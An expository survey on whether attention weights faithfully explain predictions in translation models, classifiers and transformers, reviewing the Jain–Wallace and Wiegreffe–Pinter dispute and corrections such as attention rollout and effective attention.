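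The same researchers, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, later turned the test into a score. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) defines faithfulness as the share of output words that change under all three replacements. They followed Jacovi and Goldberg in rejecting alignment error rate (AER) as a measure of faithfulness, since an explanation should be as faithful when the model is wrong as when it is right. A new German–English model scored 76% for content words and 32% for function words, and a Czech–English model scored 78% and 33%.

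Moradi and colleagues then continued training with an extra term in the objective that penalises the model for giving its original output word a high probability when the weights are replaced. The German–English scores rose to 89% and 86%, the Czech–English ones to 89% and 82%, and they reported no loss of translation quality. Some of this gain is to be expected when training and evaluation use the same replacements, but training against one replacement also helped with another. In the Czech–English model, training against shuffled weights alone raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. So how much a translation model's output depends on its attention weights is partly a result of how it is trained, and ordinary training lets the decoder choose many function words without them.

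### Transformers that attend to the full stop

Moradi and colleagues did not study transformers because their many heads may differ in faithfulness. They expected attention to be less faithful in larger models, since a decoder that is better at predicting the next word relies less on the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how much a transformer relies on the source compared with the translation it has already written. Their German-to-English model had six layers of four heads and was trained on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament.

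In the layer that aligned best, many output words had their largest weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop. Three kinds of error involving these two tokens made up 60.6% of all alignment errors at the step that outputs the word. The value vectors explain these links. The end marker's value vector had a length close to zero in every head, so a head that puts its weight there adds almost no source information to the decoder's state, which already contains the words written so far. Across five training runs, the token with the near-zero vector was sometimes the end marker and sometimes the full stop. Later researchers call tokens that collect weight in this way attention sinks.

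If this is right, the model should put more weight on these tokens when it predicts a word from its own earlier output. To check, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight noise to the embeddings of either the source words or the words already written, and measured how much the next word's probability varied. In their worked example, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the words already written, especially "ladies", and the model also put large weights on the final tokens when predicting it. The model writes the surname "Burtone" in three pieces, and the first piece depended almost entirely on the source.

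Over the whole test set, 49.1% of adpositions (words such as "of" and "for") had more than half their attention on the final tokens, against 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. The paper describes this as a difference between function words and content words, but the figure for determiners such as "the", which are also function words, was only 9.4%, lower than the 24% for nouns.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's full title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The weight on the final tokens seems to indicate how much the model used the source at all, but not which source word mattered. That is still useful, and no alignment score would reveal it. The evidence is also correlational, because the experiments perturbed embeddings and never the attention itself. Support for the link between weights and measured contributions comes mainly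 from a single sentence.

In translation, the most attended token often contributes almost nothing to the output, which counts against taking attention weights literally as explanations. Ignoring the two final tokens lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7% to 39.3% at the step that outputs the word, so the remaining weights do contain information about relevant source words, though the older aligners still did much better.

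### Newer models

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, reached a more favourable verdict on attention with a different test. They used attention and a range of attribution methods to compute maps between source and target words from two pretrained teacher transformers, Marian-MT and mBART. They then fed these maps into the attention of a smaller, untrained student model and measured how well it learned to translate from German, French and Arabic into English, on the assumption that a better explanation of the teacher should help the student more. Attention maps were among the three most helpful, while Integrated Gradients and most other gradient methods gave smaller and less consistent gains.

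However, the maps came from sentence pairs whose translation was already known, and the student received them for all target words at once. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised and that the scores are only relative. A map that shows which source word corresponds to each upcoming target word would help any student, whether or not the teacher had relied on that word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that attention did well because it captures alignment better. They also found that a map's usefulness closely tracked how well another transformer could learn to reproduce its highest scores, so attention may have done best partly because the student was also a transformer. The result is mainly evidence that attention contains good alignments, as Chen and colleagues had found.

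All these experiments used models with a separate encoder, which large language models usually lack. In a large language model, the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence. The attention weights are shared across all of it, so more weight on the words already written leaves less for the source words. *Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions* (2023) adds up the attention on these three parts in a randomly chosen example and infers that the instruction gets too little in the middle layers. ("Faithfulness" here means the translation's fidelity to the source, not the faithfulness of an explanation.) Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding about full stops is a reason for caution about such sums, because a part of the prompt can receive a large share of the weight and contribute almost nothing.

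## Does the prediction change when the attention changes?

The best-known dispute about attention concerns classifiers rather than translation models, which Jain and Wallace left for future work. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

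They tested both expectations mainly on models with one attention step and a BiLSTM, a common bidirectional recurrent encoder. In seven of the twelve datasets, the model chooses between two labels, for example to decide whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. Four others are question-answering tasks. The last is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

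### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which considers every pair of words and asks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

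Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

The table shows the average correlation between attention and each measure for some of the datasets. Cells with two figures have one for each label. The averaging encoder is a simpler model in which the vector at each position depends only on the word there.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
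|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes (absent or present) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Natural language inference | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Across all datasets, the BiLSTM's attention correlated with gradients at 0.08 to 0.47 and with leave-one-out at 0.05 to 0.44. With the averaging encoder, the correlation with gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder weakened the correlation, because each of its hidden states may depend on every word in the text.

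Part of this contrast arises because they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. They wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the model pays it the amount of attention shown in the heat map. In the averaging model, only $h_t$ depends on word $t$. Write the output as $\hat{y} = \sigma(z)$, where $z = \theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities. With the weights fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is

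$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(z)\,\alpha_t\,\frac{\partial(\theta \cdot h_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, so we should expect the two to correlate. In a BiLSTM, changing word $t$ also changes the other hidden states, so $\alpha_t$ multiplies only one of many terms. But this can't account for the whole difference between the BiLSTM and the averaging model. Leave-one-out, which lets the model recompute its weights, also agreed with attention much better in the averaging model, by about 0.375 on average.

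Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that most words in a long review hardly matter, and that the order in which two rankings put these words is mostly noise, which lowers $\tau$. They argued that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But the average $\tau$ between those two was more than 0.2 higher than the average between either one and attention, except for leave-one-out on natural language inference. They conceded that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the few most important words, and that how strong a correlation an explanation needs is subjective.

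### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace used counterfactual attention. They kept a trained model's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, and took the median change in the output. One of their examples is a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", which the model classifies as negative with 99% confidence. The heat map suggests that "waste" is largely responsible, but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference in many other texts where a single word had a large weight.

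They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without moving the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(\tilde\alpha \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \tilde\alpha)$$

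KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no position has weight in both sets. The search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to this maximum. For the negative review, it found weights that highlight "was" instead of "waste" and give the same output. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

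Patients whom the model judged to have diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search failed to find very different weights that gave the same result. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in the discharge summary are nearly decisive, so the prediction drops when they get too little weight.

The design makes alternative weights easier to find, partly because moving the weight away from "waste" does not remove the word from the model. The vector at "was" may still carry its meaning, as with "verfügbar" in Moradi and colleagues' translator.

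The limit of 0.01 also applies to probabilities, which barely change when a model is confident, even if the score before $\sigma$ changes a lot. For example, a score of about −4.6 gives an output of 0.01. New attention weights could double that score to −9.2 and still count as leaving the prediction unchanged, because any score below −3.9 gives an output between 0 and 0.02, within the limit.

Some of the alternative weights are also hardly rival explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a question-answering example where the text is "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights highlight "garden" in Sandra's sentence, while the alternative weights highlight it in John's. John's sentence is the wrong one, but the highlighted word is still the correct answer.

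### Erasing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith, working independently in the same year, used an easier test. They asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, even if those vectors no longer represent single words. They set some of a trained classifier's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the most probable label changed.

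Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted review ratings on a five- or ten-point scale. Half were hierarchical, with one attention step over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. The other half applied attention once, to all the words of the text. They built each kind with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes each word only with its near neighbours, or no encoder.

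The first test compared the vector with the highest weight to one chosen at random. Erasing the former usually changed the output probabilities more, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close. But the effect was often tiny even when the weights differed by 0.4.

In the hierarchical recurrent models, in 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, erasing the most attended sentence changed the label but erasing a random one did not. The reverse happened much less often. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the label. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these models typically attend over ten or fewer sentences. They thought redundancy might be part of the reason. A question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, any of which would be enough.

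For this reason they also erased vectors one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the label changed. With a good ranking, the label should change after few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by the product of this gradient and the weight.

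Ranking vectors by attention usually worked better than chance but often much worse than ranking them by gradient. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts where removing vectors by gradient changed the label sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where removing them by attention did. In many cases, the label changed only after many vectors were removed, whichever ranking was used. Some flat recurrent models kept their label until nearly all of the vectors were removed, including the few with high weights.

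In an appendix, Serrano and Smith report that in 14 of their 24 models, erasing only the top vector in the attention ranking changed the label more often than doing the same with the gradient ranking. Attention was thus fairly good at picking a single influential vector, and the gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several erasures to change the label.

The encoder made a large difference. Labels changed sooner with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention generally ranked the vectors as well as the gradient did, or better. These models were only 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones.

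This is better evidence than the correlations, because it does not assume the gradient is the true measure of importance. If any other ranking changes the label with fewer erasures, attention's list was longer than necessary. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because this gradient estimates the effect of changing an attention weight, which is what the test does. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator, a disappointing result for attention given that the test ignores the encoder.

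### Four tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from counterfactual weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached that component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Their search also had a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDb review has 179 words, which gave it 179 weights to adjust to match a single output number.

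They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the same two-label datasets. The table covers the four datasets they kept throughout. F1 combines precision and recall for the positive label into a score between 0 and 1. The word-by-word model is a small network that processes each word without its context, so it can't move information between positions.

| Model and its attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film review sentences) | IMDb |
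|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

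Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a version of the BiLSTM that gives every position the same attention weight. On two news datasets it did almost as well as the ordinary model, with an F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on AG News and 0.934 against 0.942 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Dropping 20 Newsgroups excluded the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results.

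The test shows whether a task requires attention, which is not quite the same as whether a trained model uses it. A model with learned weights may depend heavily on them even though another model could do the task without them. On AG News, for example, attention was hardly needed, but its correlation with gradients (0.35 to 0.42) was about as high as on most other datasets.

Training starts from random parameters, so repeating it produces a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that an adversarial search found very different weights for those patients. The variation across seeds is a useful baseline, but it does not establish that any of the models' weights are faithful.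 Two models may weight different words because they use different words, or because the weights matter little in both.

Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the BiLSTM's attention weights to a simpler, word-by-word model, froze them, and trained the rest of that model. On all four datasets, the simpler model performed better with these weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The differences ranged from large on Diabetes to very small on SST. They inferred that attention captures some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on the particular model.

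That is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the weights may help the second model even if the first did not rely on the words they mark. The same limitation applies to Nourbakhsh and colleagues' experiment with student translators.

**Training an adversary.** The fourth test meets their own objection to the counterfactual weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second BiLSTM, the adversary $a$, to imitate the predictions of the base model $b$ while producing different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

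$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the distance between output distributions that Jain and Wallace used for leave-one-out. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention away from the base model's. The adversary uses a single set of parameters for all texts, so its attention weights cannot be set freely for each one.

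The results are more favourable to Jain and Wallace than the title of the reply suggests. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the IMDb adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615, not far below the maximum, while its outputs differed from the base model's by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's. On SST, too, the adversary could change its attention greatly with almost no effect on its predictions. On Diabetes, the same $\lambda$ gave a JSD of 0.646, but F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but said that searching separately for each text had exaggerated how easy it is.

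Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversaries' weights to the word-by-word model. On IMDb it scored 0.700, far below its 0.863 with equal weights. The adversaries' weights also worked poorly on SST and Diabetes, but not on Anemia, where they had stayed closer to the base model's weights and most patients had the same label. They took this as evidence that ordinary training puts more attention on useful words, and that an adversary cannot easily reproduce this.

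The IMDb adversary classifies reviews as well as the base model does, even though its attention weights hurt a model that lacks context. Its recurrent encoder has presumably moved the relevant information to the positions that receive the weight. A heat map of these weights would mislead anyone who took the highlighted words as the adversary's reasons. Accurate predictions and a standard attention layer therefore don't guarantee that the heavily weighted words drive the output.

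### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Wiegreffe and Pinter also raised a conceptual objection, that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding another set of weights with the same output does not refute the first. This is clearest when the evidence is redundant. For the review that says both "awful" and "terrible", a heat map that highlights one word is not false just because another map could highlight the other. Jain and Wallace, who recognized this complication, thought that a model should highlight all the plausible reasons in such cases, but admitted that others may be content with a sufficient one.

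But "waste" and "was" are not redundant in this way, since nobody would infer a negative review from "was". If the output stays the same when the weight moves to "was", it did not depend on the weight being on "waste". That undermines the inference that a word is important because its weight is high. It does not show that "waste" was unimportant, because the word was still in the input. Testing that would require removing the word.

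An adversarial model can make the same predictions as the base model for different reasons, so its attention weights need not explain the base model and cannot show that the base model's own weights are unfaithful. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) relate this to Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis, which traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace compared explanations of the same decision, while Wiegreffe and Pinter compared models.

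Changing a trained model's attention weights shows how its encoder and output layer, which stay the same, respond to the new weights, even if the attention layer would never have produced them. Experimenters often change one part of a system to learn what depends on it, and leave-one-out tests do this by removing one word at a time. Some later critics went too far in rejecting the counterfactual experiments altogether. Bibal and colleagues quote Ju and colleagues (2021), who held that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

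According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued that attention cannot be a causal explanation because one cannot intervene on it while keeping everything else the same. But in a classifier with a single attention step, Jain and Wallace did change the weights while keeping every hidden state fixed. The objection is stronger for claims about words, since changing a word generally changes both the hidden states and the weights.

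The two sides agree on a fair amount. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention distributions exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for the one true, faithful account of a model. They thought attention may still provide plausible rationales, but people who treat attention as an explanation claim more than plausibility.

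### Whether gradients are a fair standard

Low correlation with another measure counts against attention only if the other measure is right. Chaszczewicz reports that Neely and colleagues (2021) criticized using agreement as a test because it assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal. They compared attention with five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two relatives of SHAP, on a BiLSTM and a small transformer. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely's group found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that consistency should not be a criterion.

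Established attribution methods disagree even on a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which considerably weakens the correlations as evidence against attention. If Integrated Gradients and SHAP also disagree with each other, a $\tau$ of 0.37 between attention and gradients does not by itself show that attention is the unreliable one.

Jain and Wallace had already said that they did not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. Their better argument was that these two measures agreed with each other more than they agreed with attention. That finding is compatible with Neely and colleagues' result, since the comparisons involve different methods and partly different models. But two measures may agree because they share a bias, so the finding is some evidence against attention, though not conclusive.

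The erasure experiments avoid most of this difficulty. Researchers can directly observe whether an erasure changes the label, and the number of erasures needed to change it is meaningful even if no attribution method is correct. However, a text vector built from the few remaining positions may be unlike any the classifier was trained on. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to reduce this problem, which keeps the vector from shrinking towards zero but cannot make it typical of the vectors in training.

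### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova asked why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction would use attention rather than methods designed for that purpose. Gradient methods, leave-one-out and similar techniques usually cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. An attention weight describes only one point in that computation, where the vectors may already mix information from several words. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could simply use the gradients.

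Convenience is a weak reason to use attention weights as explanations. Reading them takes only a forward pass, but Bastings and Filippova pointed out that a gradient needs just one additional backward pass and a single line of code. Bibal and colleagues also defended attention on the grounds that models already learn it to improve performance, so it would be useful if it also explained their predictions, and that the dispute has prompted work on more faithful kinds of attention. These arguments support studying attention, but they don't give a developer a reason to trust an existing model's attention weights over a direct measurement.

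More seriously, the purpose-built methods may fail too. Chaszczewicz describes experiments by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) on gradient-based heat maps for images. They randomised a network's parameters, or trained it on random labels, and checked whether the heat maps changed. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Many of the others produced sensible-looking maps for networks that had learned nothing useful. Later researchers cautioned that such a failure may depend on the combination of method, model and task, so failing in one setting does not show that a method fails in all of them.

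Bastings and Filippova endorsed no particular attribution method and acknowledged that some are unreliable. Their argument still holds as a comparison with attention, because attribution scores at least measure a well-defined response of the output to the input. They also allowed that attention may be useful for other goals, such as finding out what individual heads do in a transformer or helping people complete a task faster.

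### Later developments

Further experiments mostly supported the criticism of recurrent classifiers. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) repeated the shuffling test with LSTMs on several tasks and again found little change in the output. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that people can train models to produce misleading attention weights.

It is less clear how much the answer depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues objected that the case against attention as an explanation came mostly from text classification, where giving every token equal weight barely reduces performance, and that it may not apply to tasks where performance depends more on attention. Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights substantially reduce performance in translation. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention appeared to explain the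 output in tasks that involve a second text, such as translation and natural language inference.

Jain and Wallace's figures only partly support this. Attention weights correlated with gradients no more strongly for inference (0.36 to 0.42) than for film reviews, and less strongly for question answering (0.17 to 0.30). Yet Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that shuffling the weights considerably affected the answers to questions about CNN articles. For that task, the output depended on the weights even though they correlated poorly with gradients. One of Jain and Wallace's two initial expectations can therefore hold without the other, and attention weights that affect the output may still not rank the words as other measures do.

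Chaszczewicz described the dispute as ongoing in 2023, and researchers such as Sternfeld and colleagues have continued to read attention weights as explanations since. Bibal and colleagues considered how to evaluate faithfulness an open question. None of the 2019 experimenters knew independently which words their classifiers had used, so they could only compare attention with other estimates or change the weights and observe what happened.

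## Why do weight and influence come apart, and can attention be corrected?

The model multiplies each token's vector by its attention weight, adds the scaled vectors together, and passes the sum through the rest of the network. A token's influence can change at each of these stages even if its weight stays the same. Researchers have proposed corrections for most causes of this mismatch. Some agree well with the model's behaviour when tested, while others mainly make the heat maps look cleaner.

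### The size of the vectors

The weights in the softmax example are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the vectors they scale are single numbers, 0.1, 2 and −1, the contributions to the sum are 0.067, 0.490 and −0.090. The first token has two thirds of the weight but contributes the least in absolute value.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the whole product. They wrote the output of a transformer's attention head at position $i$ as

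$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $f$ combines the head's value transformation with its part of the matrix that joins the heads. In place of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ they used the length of the vector that enters the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

Kobayashi and colleagues tried this on BERT, a transformer encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts large weights on commas, full stops and the separator token that ends each paragraph, although changing the separator's weight did not affect BERT's predictions. In the Wikipedia passages, the vectors at these positions tended to be short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas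 and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The correction therefore matters most for special tokens and punctuation. Common words also have shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the weights don't reflect.

Kobayashi and colleagues also used the lengths to align words in a German-to-English transformer. In the best layer, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7% to 41.4% at the step that outputs the word, and from 29.8% to 25.0% one step later. Ferrando and Costa-jussà got a slightly larger improvement at the output step by ignoring only the end marker and the final full stop, so much of the benefit may come from discounting tokens with near-zero vectors.

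A vector's length is still an incomplete measure of its influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector has no effect on the output if nothing later in the network responds to its direction.

### Similar vectors

If every annotation is the same vector $h$, then

$$\sum_j \alpha_j h = h \sum_j \alpha_j = h$$

and the weights make no difference at all. This may explain why shuffling the weights of recurrent classifiers often changed so little. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) blamed similar hidden states for attention's failure to explain LSTM models. Adjusting the heat map can't fix this. One would have to train an encoder that keeps its hidden states distinct.

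Different weights can give the same weighted sum even when the vectors differ. With the values 0.1, 2 and −1, the original weights give a sum of 0.47. The weights 0.100, 0.452 and 0.448 give the same sum, but they rank the first token last instead of first.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the usual situation for long inputs. Stack the transformed vectors $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ as the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the head's output at one position is $\alpha T$, where $\alpha$ is the row of weights. The value vectors have $d_v$ entries (64 in BERT), so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$. If there are more tokens than that, one can find changes $\delta$ to the weights for which $\delta T = 0$, and then

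$$(\alpha + \delta)T = \alpha T.$$

The new weights must also sum to 1, which removes at most one dimension, and none may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough $\delta$ keeps them positive. At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change remain, which is 447 for an input of 512 tokens with $d_v = 64$.

This result is stronger than those of the counterfactual experiments, because the alternative weights leave the output exactly the same. But *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues considered only the step that combines the vectors, not the earlier one in which queries and keys produce the weights. That paper finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the key vectors and proposes making them smaller. The objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's in that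 the model may be unable to compute the alternative weights, even if they would give the same output.

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which corrects the weights by removing the part that has no effect on the head's output. They compute it by projecting $\alpha$ onto the directions that do affect the output. In the example, effective attention is 0.009, 0.186 and −0.093, so the second token ranks first and the third has a negative score. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges as the input gets longer. It also lacks the large peak at the separator that ordinary attention has in BERT's middle layers.

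All sets of weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. If the weights had been about 0.807, 0.193 and almost zero, the sum would again be 0.47 and the third token would again score −0.093, even though it contributed almost nothing to the output. Effective attention therefore removes irrelevant weight but can also assign relevance to a token that contributed very little. Brunner and colleagues offered it as a complementary diagnostic tool. Their evidence mostly compares it with ordinary attention and does not establish that it predicts the effect of deleting a token.

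### Contextual mixing

From the second layer of a transformer upwards, each vector a head uses already mixes information from several tokens, so knowing which vectors it used is not enough to identify the tokens it depended on. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT by computing the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to every input token and expressing its size as a share of the total. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

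A share of 10.7% is still large, because these inputs averaged 58 tokens and an equal split would give each token 1.7%. Brunner and colleagues could also recover 93% of the tokens from the last layer's vectors by applying a learned linear map and finding the nearest token in the same input. The two findings are compatible because a vector can carry enough information to identify "good" and also a great deal about the words around it. But a high weight on that vector does not show which of this information the model used.

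Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to follow the mixing back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, averages the weights over the heads of each layer to get one matrix $W_\ell$ per layer. Because the layer adds its input to the attention output, rollout gives half the weight to the position itself, and then multiplies the matrices:

$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}W_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

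Suppose a two-layer model receives the input "not good", and a classifier uses the final vector at "good". Each row below represents a position, in word order, and each column represents a position it attends to.

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

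In the last layer, "good" puts 0.7 of its weight on itself and 0.3 on "not". Rollout adds up the weights of all routes from "good" back to each input word. The total is $0.15 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.45 = 0.525$ for "not" and $0.15 \times 0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.55 = 0.475$ for "good". Rollout ranks "not" above "good" because the first layer had already mixed much of "not" into the vector at "good".

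Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow that could reach each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "not", the two routes carry 0.15 and 0.45, and for "good" they carry 0.05 and 0.55, so both words score 0.60. Flow generally spreads importance more evenly than rollout does.

They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They compared the results with gradients and with a variant of leave-one-out that replaces one word at a time with a placeholder. They also applied their methods to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. The table gives average rank correlations.

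| Scores for the input words | Word replacement, verb model | Gradients, verb model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Weights in the last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout through all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow through all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods predict the effect of replacing a word much better than the last layer's weights do. But the first layer's weights, which apply to vectors that no earlier layer has mixed, do almost as well without any correction. On DistilBERT the correlations are weak for all of the scores, though Abnar and Zuidema computed them from only 100 sentences and did not report word replacement for that model.

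Abnar and Zuidema warned that they had made many simplifying assumptions, and that in a decoder, where each position can attend only to earlier ones, both methods would favour the first tokens unless corrected. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a competing method, tested rollout on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, though the paper acknowledges that rollout was designed for encoders.

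Rollout also does not depend on which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so its map is the same whether one asks why the model chose a label or why it rejected another. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but explicitly as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the hidden vectors change.

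### Routes outside the attention weights

Attention weights can differ from influence partly because attention is only one part of a transformer layer. The residual connection, which adds a step's input to its output, carries each position's vector forward whatever the weights are. Rollout represents this by giving the residual connection a fixed share of one half. If the vector that bypasses attention is ten times as long as the vector that attention adds, this equal split greatly overstates attention's contribution.

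The feed-forward network can't bring in information from other positions, but it can amplify one part of the mixture and suppress another. A token that contributed 5% of a vector may therefore determine the output if later layers respond mainly to that 5%.

Later computation can also make all the contributions irrelevant. Suppose the sum of 0.47 from the first example goes into a unit that outputs zero for any input below 1. The three tokens contributed different amounts to the sum, but a small change to any of them would leave the output at zero. Measures that stop at the attention layer cannot detect this, which is a reason to use gradients of the final output.

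### Contributions that count against the output

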